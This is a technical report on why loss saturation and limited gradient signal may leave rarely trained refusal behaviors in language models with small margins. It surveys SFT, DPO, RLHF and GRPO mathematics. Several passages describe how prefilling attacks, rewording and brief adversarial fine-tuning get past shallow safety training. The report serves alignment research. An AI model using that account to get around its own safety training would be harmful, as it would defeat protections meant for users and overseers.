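# Loss saturation and the weakness of rarely trained safety behaviors in language models

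## Losses, margins and what makes a trained behavior shallow

Loss saturation happens when the training signal from an example shrinks as the model learns to handle that example correctly. Developers train language models by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output they want. With most losses in use, an example changes the model a lot while the model gets it wrong, and very little once the model mostly gets it right.

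The effect matters for safety because developers use these losses to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses reliably in ordinary tests may comply when the same request is put in an unusual form, or after a little further training. Saturation is one possible explanation. Training may stop strengthening the refusal while the model only narrowly favors it, especially for kinds of request that are rare in the training data. Some other possible explanations predict much the same failures.

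### From tokens to a training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the two logits are. The model picks a token, often at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

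The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, which is known during training. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, rose slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Since the batch's gradient is an average over its examples, an example with a large gradient has more influence on the step than one with a small gradient.

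### Four ways to train a refusal

Suppose a user asks a model how to break into someone's house. A base model, which has only been pretrained on a large amount of text, will continue in whatever way resembles that text, so it may well give instructions. Developers commonly use four tools, often together, to get a refusal instead.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies an example response, here a polite refusal, and trains the model to predict it token by token. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining. The data is different, and the loss skips the user's words so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

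A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, gives a whole response a single score. People, or another model, compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, such as a refusal over instructions for burglary. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to score the preferred response above the rejected one, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert writes that developers mostly make one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting. A rare kind of comparison therefore has few chances to change the reward model.

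In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The combination of human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training signal comes only from responses that the model produces during training.

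*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities, measured against those of a frozen reference copy. For the burglary request, DPO raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the instructions. The gradient weights each pair of responses between 0 and 1, and the weight is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair clearly right.

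### Margin and saturation

The margin is how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. For refusals, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "refusal preference margin" as the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer to the same prompt. Developers want this margin to be large and positive for harmful requests, but a positive margin for a harmless request means over-refusal, the problem that paper studies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which studies requests in languages that are scarce in training data, instead uses the distance between a classifier's score for a prompt and the classifier's decision threshold. The scale of these scores differs between models, so a margin of 2 in one model may be safer than a margin of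 4 in another.

The training signal shrinks as the margin grows. For example, if a model can only refuse or comply, and refusal is correct, the gradient weight (the factor by which the loss scales a training example's push on the model) is one minus the probability of refusal.

| Probability of refusing | Margin (difference in logits) | Cross-entropy loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
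| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

All three rows pass a test that checks only the model's most likely answer, but they differ in how easily a change of wording reverses the model's preference. A change that lowers the margin by 1 reverses it only in the top row, while one that lowers it by 5 also reverses it in the middle row. Moving from 99% to 99.99% would double the margin and cut the rate of compliance a hundredfold, but at 99% the push toward that improvement is already forty times weaker than it was at 60%. This weakening is called saturation, and it also happens with a full vocabulary. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the error signal of softmax cross-entropy as the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, a difference that goes to zero on examples the model classifies correctly and confidently.

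The weight never reaches exactly zero, so the margin keeps growing with further steps, but more and more slowly, at a rate that depends on the loss.

Reinforcement learning saturates for a different reason. Many current methods sample several responses to one prompt and learn from the differences between their rewards. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) calls a problem saturated when nearly every sampled answer succeeds. The rewards are then all equal, so the gradient vanishes, as it also does when every answer fails. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a bound on the gradient that shrinks as any one outcome comes to dominate, whether success, error or a safe fallback. In contrast, the cross-entropy gradient on a supplied refusal is largest when the model gives that refusal a low probability. A model that always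 complies with some odd kind of request may therefore get a strong signal from SFT and almost none from reinforcement learning. This report uses "saturation" only for cases where learning stalls because the model already succeeds.

### Two meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often describe safety training as shallow, and they do not all mean the same thing.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave "shallow" its best-known sense, which concerns position. Safety training is shallow in this sense if it changes the model mainly in the first few tokens of its response, enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally: the aligned model closely matches the training data up to some early position, and its predictions are nearly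 those of the base model beyond some later position. If something other than the model supplies the first few tokens, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. A prefilling attack does this directly, by starting the response with harmful text. Qi and colleagues call alignment deep when the model can recover from such a start.

The other sense is about how easily the model's answer changes. A behavior with a small margin is usually right, but a small change to the input or the weights can reverse it. The top row of the table is an example.

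Shallowness in position is easily confused with small margins. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow", citing evidence that about ten adversarial training examples can undo it, that it acts mostly on the first output tokens, that it needs only a small fraction of neurons, and that a single direction in the model's internal activations can carry it. Only the point about output tokens concerns position. The fact that ten examples can undo alignment may be a sign of small margins, but a model with large margins could be just as easy to undo if its alignment acts mostly on the first few tokens and the examples all affect those tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "shallow alignment hypothesis" for a third idea, that post-training changes refusals and other visible behavior more readily than it changes the model's underlying knowledge. That may also be true,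 but it doesn't establish where in the response the change occurs or how large the margins are.

Safety training can be shallow because it affects only the first few tokens or because it leaves a small margin, and a model can have one weakness without the other. Suppose safety training raises the probability of a refusing first token to 99.99% but changes nothing after the fifth token. The margin at the start is large, so rewording the request will seldom overcome it, but prefilling the opening of the response bypasses it. Now suppose a developer instead trains the model to break off and refuse from any point in a harmful response, but stops when the probability of refusal reaches 60% at each point. This training affects the whole response, but a modest rewording that lowers the refusal logit everywhere could still reverse the behavior at every point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model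 that writes an assessment before it commits to a decision, so that the effect of safety training is concentrated around that decision instead of in a stock refusal phrase. Moving the effect there does not determine how large the margin is when the model decides.

The two senses are distinct, but saturation may contribute to both. Lyu and colleagues argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it with high confidence, so the later tokens produce little gradient from the first training step on. On this account, saturation helps make safety training shallow in position, even though no token of the refusal itself is left with a small margin. The model lacks a margin in favor of refusing after a harmful opening, a context that ordinary safety data rarely contain.

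### The hypothesis and its rivals

The idea that saturation explains weak safety behavior is a chain of three claims:

1. The push on an example fades as the model learns it.
2. When training ends, rare situations are left with small margins.
3. Unusual inputs, attacks and later fine-tuning succeed by exploiting those small margins.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, come close to making this argument for refusals. They argue that DPO stops raising the score of a safe response soon after that score has gained slightly more than the harmful response's score, but safety requires a refusal to be nearly certain, not just more likely than one particular alternative. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) makes a similar argument about unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge. It argues that the loss stops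 driving further change once the model gives the unwanted words a low probability, which leaves the margins smaller than they should be and the knowledge easier to recover.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Cross-entropy and the Bradley-Terry loss fade almost by definition, but a developer can choose a loss that fades later or not at all, and a training run may end before fading has had much effect.

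The step from fading to small margins on rare situations is the least secure, because saturation also works in favor of rare examples. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 harmful requests, 999 of familiar kinds and one unusual, and the model starts with a 60% probability of refusing each. The unusual request then has a thousandth of the total weight in training. Once refusal on the familiar requests reaches 99.99%, their combined weight is about 0.1, while the unusual request, if still at 60%, has a weight of 0.4. Further training would therefore mostly improve refusal on the unusual request. A small margin survives only if something else happens. Training may stop too soon, or the model may learn an easy feature that gets the rare examples right along with the common ones, so that their loss falls too and little pressure remains to learn anything better. This second outcome is known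 as gradient starvation.

Small margins could exist without being the reason attacks succeed. A prefilling attack may get past a refusal no matter how strong it is, and a large margin on the training examples doesn't help with an input that the model processes as something entirely different from those examples.

Three rival explanations do not depend on a fading loss leaving small margins. The first is that some positions in a response get no training signal. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that under standard objectives, positions after the point where a response's harmfulness is settled get no gradient, however good the optimization. The second is that the training data never included the inputs that fail. Zhao and colleagues note that safety datasets are small and often mostly English, while the range of possible inputs is practically infinite. Qi and colleagues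 note that people do not naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse. The third is that the model relies on superficial cues, for example when refusals depend on the formatting around a chat message or on alarming words rather than on what the user intends. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in reasoning models in *DeShortcut-Align*.

These explanations differ mainly in emphasis. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the easy cue brings the reward close to its maximum early on, which leaves little signal for learning intent. If so, saturation would explain why the cue persists.

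Four kinds of evidence can help determine whether loss saturation or poor data coverage makes rarely trained safety behaviors weak. Derivations can show how fast the gradient shrinks for a given loss and which positions in a response receive any gradient, but not how far a real training run gets before it ends. Controlled experiments can show that saturation causes a feature to go unlearned, because researchers decide which cues are easy and which examples are rare, but the models are often small and the data artificial. Measurements of aligned models can show whether refusals of rare requests have smaller margins and whether attacks succeed where the margins are smallest. Poor coverage could produce the same pattern, since a model is likely to be unsure of inputs unlike any in its training data. Trials of remedies can separate the two explanations if they change the loss and hold the data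 fixed, or the reverse. Many remedies change both, so a gain in robustness does not show which explanation is right.

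## Theory: how quickly each loss stops pushing

The gradient of a loss on one example is the gradient weight multiplied by the gradient of the margin. The gradient weight is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin m rises. It depends only on the loss and the current margin, and we can derive it exactly for every common loss. The gradient of the margin depends on the model and the input, and nobody can write it down for a real language model, which limits what we can learn from derivations alone.

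### The gradient weight of each loss

The Bradley-Terry loss, also called the logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Its gradient weight is σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m), where σ is the logistic function. This weight equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong preference. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Once the margin is large, each further unit divides the weight by about 2.7, a pattern called an exponential tail.

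DPO uses the same curve with a different margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives the full loss. Each response has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the frozen reference copy. The margin is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, with the difference multiplied by a constant β that the developer chooses, often about 0.1.

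For softmax cross-entropy, the weight is one minus the probability of the right token. *Gradient dissent in language model training and saturation* (Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish) splits the gradient into an attractive part, which raises the right token's logit by this amount, and a repulsive part, which lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its probability. The weight is again σ(−m) if m is the log-odds of the right token against all the other tokens combined.

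Other losses have tails of a different shape. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and two alternatives to it, SLiC and IPO, apply three standard classification losses to the same margin. SLiC uses the hinge loss, which pushes with constant force until the margin reaches a target and then stops. IPO uses a squared loss, which pulls the margin toward a target from both sides, so it weakens a preference that has grown too strong. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) studies losses with a polynomial tail, which fall as a negative power of the margin. One example is 1/(1 + m) for a positive margin m, with gradient weight 1/(1 + m)².

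| Margin | Logistic (Bradley-Terry, DPO) | Hinge, target 1 (SLiC) | Squared, target 1 (IPO) | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0 | −18 | 0.0083 |

At a margin of 10, the polynomial loss still pushes about 180 times as hard as the logistic loss. The hinge and squared losses stop pushing much earlier than either.

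Whether a loss should stop pushing depends on the purpose. Tang and colleagues point out that on data the model can separate perfectly, the logistic loss keeps driving the score difference toward infinity. They treat this as a weakness of DPO because the model drifts far from its reference copy. In their summarization test, the losses performed similarly once the researchers had tuned β for each. But that test measured average quality, which can hide what happens to a behavior that few prompts call for.

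### Relative margins and absolute probabilities

DPO and cross-entropy share a curve but stop at different places, because they measure different things.

DPO measures change from the reference model. At the start of training the model and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whether the model already refuses or is much more likely to comply. For example, on a harmful request, the reference model's log-probability might be 60 higher for the harmful answer than for the refusal. With β = 0.1, once training has moved this difference by 50 in the refusal's favor, the margin is 5 and the push is about 75 times weaker than at the start. The harmful answer is still e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the refusal.

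The margin is also measured against a single rejected response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives the DPO loss as a function of only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the loss does not change, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be harmful too. Zhao and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on this gap.

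However, how early DPO's gradient fades depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means the refusal has become e^50 times as likely relative to the harmful answer as before training. A 100-token response can accumulate this change at half a unit of log-probability per token, without any large change to the first few tokens. IPO stops sooner. *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives IPO's target for the difference in log-ratios as 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1, or a factor of about 150 in relative probability.

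Cross-entropy depends on the absolute probability of the right token, so it keeps pushing hard until that token is more likely than all the alternatives combined. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right token's logit is 10 higher than every other token's. A pairwise logistic loss comparing the right token with any one other token would have a margin of 10 and would have almost stopped pushing. But the other tokens together still have 82% of the probability, so the cross-entropy weight is 0.82.

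A model that refuses 99.9% of the time may still give low probability to the particular refusal in a training example, because that refusal is one wording among many. Cross-entropy then produces a sizeable gradient, but most of it adjusts the model's phrasing. The part that would make the model more likely to refuse is already small.

### A common behavior and a rare one

A small mathematical model shows what the logistic weight does to rare behavior. Two behaviors fill 99% and 1% of the training data. They use separate parameters, so training on one does not affect the other, and both start with a margin of 0. If a behavior fills a fraction f of the data, its margin grows at the rate

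dm/dt = f·σ(−m) = f/(1 + e^m),

where t is training time, in units that the learning rate sets. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating gives

m + e^m = 1 + f·t.

The failure rate is σ(−m), the probability of the wrong answer.

| Training time | Common behavior: margin, failure rate | Rare behavior: margin, failure rate | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6, 1% | 0.4, 39% | 0.015 |
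| 1,000 | 6.9, 0.1% | 2.2, 10% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 9.2, 0.01% | 4.6, 1% | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 | 11.5, 0.001% | 6.9, 0.1% | 0.00002 |

At time 1,000 the rare behavior still fails one time in ten, but the mean loss is only 0.002, so a developer who watched only the mean loss would think training had finished.

After the early phase, the failure rate is close to 1/(f·t), so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as much training and adds about 2.3 to the margin. Each further increase of the same size takes more training than the last, though any margin can be reached in this model with enough training. The rare behavior needs 99 times as much training as the common one to become equally reliable. If training stops at a fixed time, the rare behavior's margin is lower by about 4.6, the logarithm of 99.

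In the same formula, counting each rare example k times replaces f with k·f, which adds about ln k to the margin. A weight of 10 adds about 2.3 and, at time 1,000, cuts the rare failure rate from 10% to 1%. An offset raises the margin more directly. Amini and colleagues subtract a chosen amount from the DPO margin inside the loss, more for pairs in which one response is much worse, so the push fades only after the margin exceeds that amount. With an offset of 5, the gradient weight at a margin of 5 is 0.5, the same as at a margin of 0 without the offset. For large margins, this has the same effect as multiplying the example's weight by e^5, or about 150, but without the huge gradients that such a weight would cause early in training.

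A loss with a different tail can increase a rare behavior's margin faster. With a hinge loss and a target margin of 7, the rare behavior's margin grows at a constant rate of 0.01 and reaches the target at time 700, compared with about 110,000 under the logistic loss. The hinge loss stops pushing once the margin reaches the target, so the developer must know in advance how much margin is enough. Under the polynomial loss 1/(1 + m), the margin obeys (1 + m)³ = 1 + 3f·t. At time 10,000, the rare margin is 5.7, compared with 4.6 under the logistic loss. More importantly, a weight of k multiplies 1 + m by roughly the cube root of k, whereas under the logistic loss it only adds ln k to m.

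Some of this pattern also holds in real networks, which are more complex. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) solved the equations for a network with one hidden layer, under the strong assumption that each class consists of one repeated input. The time needed to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to the class's frequency, as in the model above. With cross-entropy, the logit grows no faster than the logarithm of time, while with the hinge loss it grows exponentially until it reaches the target. Unlike the simple model, their network learns slowly at first, because both layers must grow before either has much effect. A rare behavior may spend most of a short fine-tuning run in this slow phase. It would then be weak because training had barely begun on it, rather than because the loss had saturated.

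The training needed to reduce the loss may also grow faster than the simple model implies. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer softmax model to imitate a fixed "teacher" whose predictions put nearly all the probability on one token. For a long middle stretch of training, the loss fell as one over the cube root of time, so halving it took eight times as much training, compared with twice as much in the model with two behaviors. The difference comes from variety in the inputs. However large the logits become, two tokens nearly tie on some inputs, and those inputs account for most of the remaining loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues found the same exponent in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Safety fine-tuning is shorter and starts from a trained model,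 so the exponent may not carry over. But harmful requests vary too, and some probably lie close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

Contradictory labels do limit how large the margin can grow. If 1% of the examples of a rare behavior show the model complying where it should refuse, and nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest, the opposing pushes balance at a 99% refusal rate. The margin then stops at ln 99, about 4.6, however long training lasts. For a behavior with only a few hundred examples, a handful of mislabeled ones is enough to set a limit this low.

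### When behaviors share features

Behaviors in a language model share parameters. A feature that helps the model refuse familiar harmful requests will also raise the margin on a rare request that contains it. The rare behavior then improves as fast as the common one, without extra training.

The same sharing can also cause gradient starvation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named the effect and proved a bound on it. In their setup, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of the examples also contain a second. Either feature alone identifies the class perfectly. Training stops when the model reaches a set confidence on every example. Under mild assumptions, the second feature by itself then produces a margin at most λ times as large as the first feature does.

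The bound is far worse for the rare feature than the gap in the model of separate behaviors, because rarity divides the margin instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it. If the common feature reaches a margin of 9.2 (99.99% confidence) and λ is 1%, a rare behavior with its own parameters would trail by about 4.6 and fail 1% of the time. A rare feature that shares its examples with the common one would have a margin of at most 0.09, so the model would be right at most about 52% of the time on an input that contains only that feature.

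Measuring margins on the training data would not reveal the problem, because every training example contains the common feature and so none looks weak.

### The pull toward hard examples

Saturation also favors rare examples, which is a serious objection to blaming it for the weakness of rarely trained behaviors. In the model with two behaviors, at time 1,000, a rare example has a weight of 0.10 and a common one has a weight of 0.001. This hundredfold difference almost exactly cancels the difference in frequency, so from then on the rare examples, which make up 1% of the data, receive about as much total push as the other 99%.

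Language models show a similar shift during training. Mircea and colleagues found that the roughly 1,000 most frequent tokens saturate quickly, and that later learning happens mainly among the many infrequent ones. They also found that learning can stall without the weights fading. In small models that had stopped improving, the attractive and repulsive parts of the gradient grew very large but pointed in opposite directions, so they canceled. A model can therefore stop learning rare tokens while each example still produces a large gradient.

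The best-known theorem on this subject supports the objection in the long run. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with logistic loss on separable data, which some setting of the weights classifies without error. The loss has no minimum at any finite setting, so the weights grow forever, roughly as the logarithm of time. Their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible for weights of a given size. This happens because an example's push shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. An example with a margin of 10 pushes about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 20, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter, however few they are.

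On this result, gradient descent eventually prioritizes the examples it handles worst, including rare ones, but this takes a very long time. Soudry and colleagues prove that while the loss falls as 1/t, the remaining gap to the maximum margin shrinks only as 1/log t. In the model with two behaviors, the maximum-margin solution gives both the same margin. The rare margin is 32% of the common one at time 1,000, 50% at 10,000, and 60% at 100,000. It would not reach 90% until about 10^20. Developers fine-tune for a few passes over the data, often just one, so the limit is a poor guide to the model they release. The theorem does explain why training can still be worthwhile after errors reach zero, since the margins keep improving even when the loss is tiny.

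The limit also depends on the tail of the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the theorem to losses that fall faster than any polynomial and shows that it fails for polynomial tails. That failure can be useful because it lets the weights on training examples keep their influence. Wang and colleagues explain that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it, which does not move the maximum-margin solution. Weights therefore have no effect on the direction that an exponential-tailed loss reaches in the limit. A weight of k adds a fixed ln k to an example's margin, and this matters less and less as the margins grow without bound. In experiments with image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found a practical benefit from using weights with a polynomial-tailed loss.

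The maximum margin may not even be good for the rare class. Wang and colleagues analyze two clusters of points in a very high-dimensional space, where one cluster supplies most of the training data but both are equally common in the test data. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier there misclassifies at least one in eight test points. A polynomial-tailed loss can drive the error toward zero if the weight on the rare class is about the cube of the imbalance between the classes. The cube offsets the effect of that loss, under which margins scale with the cube root of the weights. Equal margins on the training examples therefore don't guarantee good performance on new examples of the rare class.

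Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If all gradients shrink together, the division cancels much of the shrinkage, and margins can grow faster than logarithmically. If a rare behavior had its own parameters, Adam would also take larger steps on them than their small average gradient suggests, which would narrow the gap with the common behavior. But Adam does not undo gradient starvation, because it rescales a parameter's combined gradient and cannot restore the weight of individual examples within it. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam changes which solution training favors. Schedules that reduce the learning rate toward zero at the end of a run make it harder for the rare behavior to catch up late in training.

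None of these losses acts directly on an input missing from the training data, because the total gradient is a sum over the training examples. Such an input can gain margin only through features it shares with those examples. Saturation may limit this gain, but so may the choice of examples.

### The same stop in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the weight approaches zero when the success rate is near either 0 or 1. If a response earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the success rate p. With p = σ(m), the slope of the expected reward with respect to the margin m is p(1 − p). This is almost equal to the cross-entropy weight, 1 − p, when p is near 1, but much smaller when p is near 0. At a success rate of 0.1%, the cross-entropy weight on a supplied correct answer is 0.999, while the reinforcement learning weight is about 0.001.

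Developers estimate this slope from a limited number of samples, so the signal is patchy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the exact update for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of the G answers in a group succeed, the update is the difference between the average gradients of the successful and failed answers, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when the group splits evenly and 0 when all the answers succeed or all fail.

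If a model refuses a certain harmful request 99.9% of the time, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a failure, and the rest produce no gradient. When a group contains one failure, GRPO's factor is 0.24, about half its maximum, but the average over all groups is about 0.004. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation, multiplies by the square of the factor instead. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the exact average of that square as p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, or about 0.0009 here. In both versions, the average push is proportional to the failure rate once failures are rare. The margin therefore still grows logarithmically, as it does with the logistic loss, and GRPO's division only makes it move about four times as fast.

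Groups without signal are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used about 216,000 mathematics problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rate had been measured over 64 attempts each. With eight answers per group, 44% of groups would give no gradient. The share would fall to 32% with 16 answers and 17% with 64. In a simulated training run, the share rose toward 100% as the prompts became easy.

Many groups carry no gradient because every answer fails. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, when the success rate was low. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems on which every answer failed, with a correlation of −0.86. This correlation is weak evidence about cause, since a weaker model will fail more problems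 completely. A count of groups with no gradient can therefore be evidence of saturation only if it separates groups where every answer fails from groups where every answer succeeds.

Safety training may run into the same shortage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with eight responses to each. Another model graded the responses, so eight complete refusals would all earn the same reward. On 200 separate harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses was 15.4% before training and 15.2% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and compares total reward across all the prompts, cut the share to 9.9%. This method does not need rewards to differ within a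 group, so the contrast fits the idea that groups with identical rewards held GRPO back. However, the experiment cannot show that saturation was to blame, because the runs differed in other ways. The GRPO run used different data and a different sampling budget, and the successful version of evolution strategies also pulled the weights back toward their starting values. Without that pull, evolution strategies reached only 13.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

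*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys some of the proposed ways to recover a signal. DAPO discards silent groups and samples new ones. RL-ZVP builds a learning signal from the model's uncertainty about each token, even when all the rewards are the same. Because the share of silent groups differs greatly between tasks, MT-GRPO shifts effort toward the tasks that most need it. Resampling takes many responses when a behavior is already reliable. At a failure rate of 0.1%, DAPO would need about 63 groups of 16, or roughly 1,000 responses, to find one group containing a failure.

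*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* addresses that drawback. It argues that informative failures still exist on saturated problems, but ordinary sampling seldom reaches them. Its method starts the model partway through an answer that went wrong, where failure is much more likely, and trains it from there. This consistently improved reasoning performance over the starting model.

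## Theory: why later parts of a response may get no training signal

The main alternative to the saturation explanation is that some parts of a response get no training signal, whatever the shape of the loss. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning hardly corrects what a model would write after a harmful opening, because the model almost never produces such an opening and so is almost never penalized for what follows.

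### Expected harm, token by token

Young turns this idea into a theorem. The theorem takes one prompt and a harm function, which gives every complete response a score from 0 (harmless) to 1. Training minimizes

λ·E[Harm] + KL(model ‖ base),

where E[Harm] is the average harm of the model's own responses, λ sets how much harm counts, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. This is the usual RLHF objective, with harm in place of a negative reward.

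The proof tracks the expected harm as the model writes. Let h_t be the average harm over all the ways the model might finish a response after its first t tokens. Each new token may raise or lower h_t, but these changes average to zero because the previous value already averages over every possible next token. This makes h_t a martingale. Young calls the mean squared change at position t the harm information, I_t. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information of all positions adds up to the total variance of harm.

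The score function of a token is the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions, where position t contributes the average of

Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t))

over the preceding tokens y_<t. Moves before position t drop out because they are already fixed when the model picks token t, and later moves drop out because they average to zero whichever token it picks. Training therefore acts on a position only if some of the tokens available there lead to more harm than others.

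If the first k tokens always determine the harm score, h_t is constant after position k. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so positions beyond the horizon contribute nothing to the gradient. Real training runs estimate the gradient from a few samples, so later tokens still receive random updates, but these average to zero.

When early tokens mostly but not completely settle the outcome, the gradient at position t is at most proportional to the square root of I_t. If λ is small and each position has its own parameters, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model at position t is at most of order λ²·I_t. Divergence should therefore be concentrated at the positions that determine whether the response is harmful, which is consistent with the early peak that Qi and colleagues measured.

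### A three-token example

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the first is "Sure" with probability 40% and "Sorry" with probability 60%. Every response that begins with "Sure" has a harm of 1, and every other response has a harm of 0.

Expected harm starts at 0.4, becomes 1 if the first token is "Sure" or 0 if it is "Sorry", and then stays there. The harm information is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at the first token and zero at the second and third. Let the margin be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Raising the margin slightly changes the log-probability of "Sure" at a rate of −0.6 and that of "Sorry" at a rate of 0.4. The covariance between this rate and harm is 0.4 × 1 × (−0.6) = −0.24, so a larger margin lowers expected harm. At the second and third tokens the covariance is zero, because no choice there changes the harm.

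A different loss would not help. Any function of the harm score still depends only on the first token, and any function of expected harm multiplies the gradient at every position by the same factor.

The optimal solution is shallow too. The objective is lowest when each response's probability is its base probability times e^(−λ·Harm), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 5, the log-odds of "Sure" fall by 5, which lowers its probability from 40% to about 0.45%. The second and third tokens keep their base probabilities. The first-token margin also stops at 5 above its starting value, however long training lasts. A small margin after RLHF may therefore come from the KL penalty rather than from saturation.

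### When the harm score gives credit for recovery

The example treats a response as fully harmful even if the model says "Sure" and then refuses. An exact harm horizon requires this, because softmax gives every continuation some probability and the horizon is exact only if no continuation would change the score. But most people would call a response harmless if the model broke off before giving any harmful information.

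Suppose instead that after "Sure" the model breaks off at the second token 1% of the time, and the response is then harmless. The harm information is now about 0.004 at the second token, compared with 0.235 at the first, so the second token gets a weak signal instead of none.

The best solution also changes, because the same formula now raises the log-odds of breaking off after "Sure" by λ. With λ = 5, the probability of recovery rises from 1% to 60%. This is compatible with Young's bound on divergence, because the bound averages over the model's own responses and few of those begin with "Sure". But it undercuts Young's broader conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well they are optimized, since the standard objective favors recovery when responses that recover get a lower harm score.

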